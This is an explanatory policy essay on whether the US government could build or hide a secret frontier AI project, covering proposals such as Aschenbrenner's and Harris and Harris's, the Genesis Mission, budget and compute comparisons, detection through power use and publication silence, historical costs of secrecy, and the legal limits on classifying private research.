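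Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the private project Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that the institute was scaling back these lines of research. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work.

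Secrecy may have had little to do with the failure. The project aimed to replace gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections by which nearly all modern neural networks learn, with something easier to understand and control. That would have been unlikely to succeed whoever attempted it. Soares was unsure whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory, and he didn't mention the disclosure policy as a possible cause.

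Outside critics might have helped to find the answer, and to find it sooner. O'Brien and colleagues described one of their own failures in some detail. Following an earlier success at Anthropic, they tried to strengthen their filter by training models on false biology, but this often raised the models' scores on the hazard test. Other researchers can now avoid that approach or work out what went wrong. MIRI's two reports describe its private research only in general terms, so outsiders can't avoid its failed approaches, work out why they failed, or judge whether any of the research would have been dangerous to publish.

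## A proposed secret national AI project

Since 2024, several people have proposed that the US government build the most capable AI itself, or take charge of the companies that build it, under the kind of security it uses for weapons. The public would then depend on what the government chose to release, whereas classified programmes now depend largely on what companies publish or agree to sell.

### What the proposals ask for

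The idea reached a wide audience in June 2024 through *Situational Awareness*, a long essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024). He predicted that the government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could handle superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that the work would end up in a SCIF, a secure facility for classified information. Aschenbrenner has founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he has a financial interest in his forecasts being taken seriously.

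That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI its top recommendation. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the aim was to surpass anything China had created. According to MeriTalk, the Commission also proposed a role for the Pentagon. It recommended long-term contracts for AI and data-centre companies but did not specify which research should be secret. The Obsolete Newsletter objected that the Commission was calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence".

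In April 2025, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) set out a more detailed plan, based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including laboratory staff, intelligence professionals and former special-forces operators. Harris and Harris conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories, so the United States has no lead until it secures them. They call for a new data centre with security designed in from the start, and for operations to disrupt rival countries' projects. Outsiders can't check much of this because most of the interviewees are anonymous and parts of the published version are redacted.

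Harris and Harris mainly want to keep methods from China, not from American universities. Keeping them from China alone would be hard in practice, because Chinese laboratories can read anything that American academics can.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) opposes such a project. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) concede that central control would limit the spread of dangerous models and so reduce misuse, but they rate the risks of war, loss of control of the AI and lasting authoritarian rule as high. They would rather build the means for an international halt. They also list as an open research question how to measure the American lead that the project is supposed to protect.

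### What the government has set up

The government's nearest equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It requires the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in one secure platform and to train models for fields such as fusion, biotechnology and new materials. Universities and companies can take part if they pass vetting. Rules on classified information apply, so some of the work may be secret.

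Most of the Genesis Mission is evidently not secret. Darío Gil, who directs it, wants to offer its tools to all American scientists and engineers and to collaborators abroad. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that research teams typically keep ownership of their inventions and that the Department of Energy received more than 5,000 proposals. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first-year total at 297 projects. Some concern national security, but no public document describes an attempt to train a general frontier model in secret.

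In October 2026 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI). According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its leader oversees all the American intelligence agencies. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says that the force will not function as a secret laboratory. The force has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* lists the Pentagon's Emil Michael among its other leaders and says that it will also review how the government learns of breaches and hacks.

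The latest news points towards supervising AI companies rather than replacing them. On 4 December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reported talks between officials and AI companies about the voluntary accord the companies signed in September. The companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a separate Justice Department unit that is to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals. Such protection is part of what Harris and Harris asked for.

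None of these bodies is known to run a classified training programme. The closest public signs of one are still the Pentagon's plan to fine-tune commercial models on secret data and the June 2026 order for high-security facilities to run future systems. The force's report is due around the start of February 2027 and could recommend something more ambitious.

### Whether a secret project could already be ahead

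Government AI budgets are small compared with what companies spend.

| Money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Capital spending planned for 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | about $725 billion |
| All US intelligence programmes, fiscal year 2024 | about $106 billion |
| Pentagon request for autonomy and AI, fiscal year 2026 | $13.4 billion |
| Federal agencies' commitments to the Genesis Mission | over $5 billion |
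| Companies' commitments to the Genesis Mission | $2.5 billion |
| Senate draft ceiling for Genesis work at the Energy Department, fiscal year 2027 | about $0.47 billion |

These figures aren't strictly comparable. Much of the companies' spending pays for machines that serve customers, and most of the Pentagon's request was for drones and other vehicles. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. CAISI, now CAISSI, gets $10 million a year to test frontier models, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

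The government publishes only the total of its intelligence budget, so an agency could have hidden a programme as large as OpenAI's in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing that year, roughly 5 percent of the intelligence total. To keep up with the companies' spending since then, the agency would have had to take a large share of the money for satellites, intercepts and staff.

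Computing power is similarly concentrated. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues compiled data on 500 machines and found that companies' share of the total computing power had risen from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. The data covers perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity and would omit any machine a government had hidden, so the percentages can't rule out a secret one. But the known government machines have fallen far behind. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had less than a quarter of the computing power of xAI's largest machine.

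El Capitan is much more powerful than Venado and is used mainly for classified nuclear-weapons work. It has about 44,500 processors, each roughly as fast as one of Venado's. On the same assumptions, it could perform the 5 × 10²⁶ operations of Grok 4's training run in about 11 months. The government already owns a classified machine that could train a model on the scale of those from mid-2025. But weapons scientists would have to give it up for most of a year, and the final training run is only part of the work of developing a model. By the time the run finished, the companies would have more advanced models.

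People who have looked into the matter write as though no secret project exists. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that "the government doesn’t really know what’s going on in the labs". Harris and Harris add that American agencies can't lawfully spy on American companies, whereas China's can, so Beijing might sometimes know more about OpenAI's advances than Washington does. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin raises the possibility that China has fuller access to American frontier models than the US government has, because it can steal their parameters. If he is right, a secret Chinese programme could match the frontier without having trained any models itself.

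The remark about the government's ignorance predates the NSA's use of Mythos, and the person who made it might not have known about a closely held programme. Still, the remark and the budgets together make a secret American lead in general capability unlikely.

### How large an open national project could be

A government that stopped trying to hide its project could do much more. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated the largest training run that the United States could manage by the end of 2027. At its peak the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of the country's output, which would be $122 billion a year today. The Apollo programme reached 0.8 percent, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho assumed three years of spending at the Apollo rate, with a fifth of the money going on things other than hardware. They assumed that chips would give 30 percent more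 computation per dollar each year and that the run would last 100 days. This gives

1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

A second calculation, based on NVIDIA's projected US sales, gives 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The final estimate is 2 × 10²⁹, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that of the largest training run known at the time. By this estimate, the project would make a run of that size possible about two years earlier than otherwise expected.

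The estimate includes only money, chips and electricity as limits. Berg and Ho point out that very large training runs also need trial runs at intermediate sizes, which take time regardless of funding. A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, could prompt a national project but also cut off its supply of chips.

Since Berg and Ho wrote, companies have raised their spending far beyond the budget of this hypothetical project. The four firms plan to spend three times $244 billion in 2026, an average of about $180 billion each. New government money would therefore add less than it would have in 2025. The state's main advantage would be its power to combine what the companies already have. Berg and Ho think this would multiply the largest project's computing power by four or five and save about a year.

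### Whether outsiders would notice

Georgy Flyorov showed in 1942 that a secret programme can be detected from what its scientists stop publishing. In 1940 he and another Soviet physicist, Konstantin Petrzhak, had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside cause, and they reported it in an American journal. Two years later Flyorov, by then an air-force lieutenant stationed near Voronezh, went to the university library there to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no responses, and saw that the best-known physicists in the field had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb in secret, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

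His inference was correct but probably not decisive. The historian David Holloway describes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) how Soviet spies had already obtained reports of the British work in 1941. The letter gave Moscow independent support for the spies' reports, and the Soviet leadership ordered research to resume in September 1942.

Physicists had begun withholding papers before any government required it. According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), Leo Szilard was probably the first to do so, in February 1940. Another withheld paper showed that carbon would work well for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. How much the missing paper mattered is uncertain, since at least one German physicist identified the impurities behind the error, and the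 army may simply have found pure graphite too expensive. Withholding papers kept a valuable result from Germany, but it also revealed the programme's existence to another country.

Flyorov's clue would be harder to interpret today. Fission research was an academic subject in which everyone published, so silence stood out. Leading AI companies have already stopped publishing much of their work, so a researcher who publishes nothing may work at one of them. Job changes would be more revealing. Harris and Harris describe Silicon Valley gossip as a surprisingly reliable guide to what the laboratories will do next, and people would presumably hear through it if a few hundred leading researchers left for an unnamed employer.

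A project on Berg and Ho's scale would be impossible to hide physically. It would use 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City's average of 5.7, and the equivalent of 27 million H100s, NVIDIA's leading chip of 2023. Analysts can find data centres from building permits and satellite images, and estimate their power from rooftop cooling equipment. A sudden shortage of chips for everyone else would be another sign.

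A smaller project is a different matter. Suppose an agency wanted to repeat Grok 4's training run and could take a year over it. With each H100 doing 10¹⁵ operations a second for 40 percent of the time, it would need

5 × 10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 40,000 chips.

At the prices and power consumption that Berg and Ho use, these would cost about $1.8 billion and draw 56 megawatts. The cost is less than 2 percent of the value they give for the AI hardware in the United States in mid-2025, so an agency could probably buy the hardware through a contractor without disturbing the market. The NSA's data centre in Utah was reportedly designed for 65 megawatts, and outsiders can't tell what its computers are doing even though its location is public.

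The chips and power required also fall over time. If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability every eight months, as Epoch estimated, an agency starting 16 months after Grok 4's release could match it with about 10,000 chips and 14 megawatts. A project is therefore easier to hide the further it is behind the frontier. An agency hiding a project that is ahead of the frontier would need better methods than the companies have, or a very large number of machines in places where they would not attract suspicion.

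Engineers have some ways to spread a training run over several sites. In 2023 Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, in which separate groups of chips train copies of a model and combine the results only occasionally, which cuts the data they exchange by a factor of about 500. The company Prime Intellect used a version of it in 2024 to train a ten-billion-parameter model on machines on three continents. That run took thousands of times less computation than training Grok 4, so it doesn't prove that a distributed frontier run would work. If such a run did work, the 56 megawatts could come from ten ordinary-sized sites. Barnett and Scher think that AI projects are probably easy to see now, while training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change.

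A secret project would be easier to hide in a commercial cloud. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI computing for the US government, adding almost 1.3 gigawatts in cloud regions that include its secret and top-secret ones. It planned to start building in 2026, so the new capacity can't have produced a secret frontier model yet. Once it is running, outsiders will know that the government has access to enough classified computing for a frontier training run, but they won't know whether it is training models or running other people's, so electricity use will be much weaker evidence against a secret project than it is today.

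### What secrecy would cost

*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, measures what happened when scientists in opposing camps lost access to each other's work during the First World War and the boycott of German and Austrian scientists that followed. It compares scientists in fields that had relied on leading research from abroad with scientists in fields that had relied on leading research from home. Both groups lived through the war, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the lost contact.

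After 1914, scientists who had depended on foreign work published fewer papers in top journals, produced less research that led to Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. Those who had relied on the most-cited 1 percent of research lost twice as much productivity as those who had relied on the top 3 percent, and the most able scientists lost the most in absolute terms. AI researchers outside a secret national project would be in a similar position, because they would lose access to the most advanced work.

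Gross's study of wartime patents concerns the people whose own work was secret. He compared technical fields with many secrecy orders to those with few, which let him attribute firms' long move away from the restricted fields to the orders themselves. Companies whose AI methods became secret might similarly put their best people on problems whose results they could still sell abroad.

A national project would also lose people. Harris and Harris say that a large fraction of the researchers in American frontier laboratories are Chinese nationals, and treat this as a security problem. If the project excluded these researchers, some would go to Chinese laboratories and take their knowledge with them.

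The Manhattan Project is the obvious counterexample. The US Army took charge in August 1942 and tested a bomb less than three years later, in July 1945. By then the project had spent about $2 billion and employed around 130,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, insisted on compartmentation, which meant people learned only what their own jobs required.

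Secrecy was workable in the Manhattan Project for several reasons. The basic discoveries had come from open research, as Mark and Scher note, and the remaining work was largely infrastructure. The project's leaders also knew what success would look like. In addition, Robert Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to make an important exception to his rule of compartmentalization and let the scientists at Los Alamos discuss the whole problem with each other.

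Elsewhere, compartmentation was dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman later described how staff at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee were storing uranium without knowing how much could safely be kept together. He had to go there and explain the physics before they could design a safe plant. Compartmentation also failed to stop Soviet spies at Los Alamos, and the bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1949 closely followed an American design. The project kept its secret from the American public much better than from the Soviet Union, a pattern the Defense Science Board complained of in 1970.

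AI research resembles the bomb in needing huge facilities, but developers are still changing their methods from one year to the next, and they learn about faults partly from millions of users. A project that took over the leading companies would begin with a lead nonetheless. If the best remaining public models were open-weight ones four months behind, and secrecy slowed the project to 80 percent of the public field's pace (an invented figure), its lead after *t* months would be

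4 − 0.2*t* months,

and would be gone after 20 months. If pooled computing power let it advance 50 percent faster instead, it would be 14 months ahead by then. The second outcome is more plausible at first. The project would have most of the chips, while public laboratories would lose the frontier models that they imitate and distil. Secrecy would probably do more harm later, as the shared stock of published ideas ran down and the project had to find everything itself. Chinese laboratories, which publish much of the open research and are beyond the reach of American classification, could postpone or prevent that.

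### How the government could classify private research

The simplest way for the government to make a company's AI research secret is to pay for it. Under the executive order that governs classification, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or has had it produced. A company that signs a contract for secret work accepts that the work will be classified, as defence contractors do. The order doesn't cover research that a company funds itself for its own products.

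The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private inventors. If an agency thinks publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office must order it kept secret, and the inventor can go to prison for disclosing it. About 6,000 of these orders are in force. But the law applies to patent applications, and an AI company that keeps a training method as a trade secret doesn't file one for it.

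Seizing a company outright would need an act of Congress. In 1952 President Truman took over the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to. Export controls can be imposed more quickly, as Anthropic found in June 2026, but they restrict who may receive a technology and generally exempt published research.

Congress could pass a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, whether or not that person works for the government. Mark and Scher regard the Act as the best precedent for AI. They favour restrictions on dangerous AI, which makes their concessions about the legal obstacles more credible. They argue that courts would see classifying research as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication. Such bans are presumptively unconstitutional.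 The government would have to show that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to the public, which is difficult for a paper describing a slightly more efficient training method.

The First Amendment protects academic papers most strongly, and may protect research in companies somewhat less. Mark and Scher think it probably protects algorithms but not a model's trained parameters. If so, the government could restrict the release of an open-weight model much more easily than it could restrict a paper explaining how to make one.

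The court case closest to AI concerns encryption. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued because export rules required a licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. A district court agreed in 1996 that the source code was speech. The government later relaxed its rules and the case ended without a Supreme Court ruling, so judges are free to decide differently about AI.

The government has tried to enforce the nuclear law against a publisher only once. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author had pieced the design together from unclassified sources and interviews. While the magazine was appealing, a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. Officials would face the same difficulty in keeping secret a method like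 o1's, which other laboratories were close to finding from the published literature.
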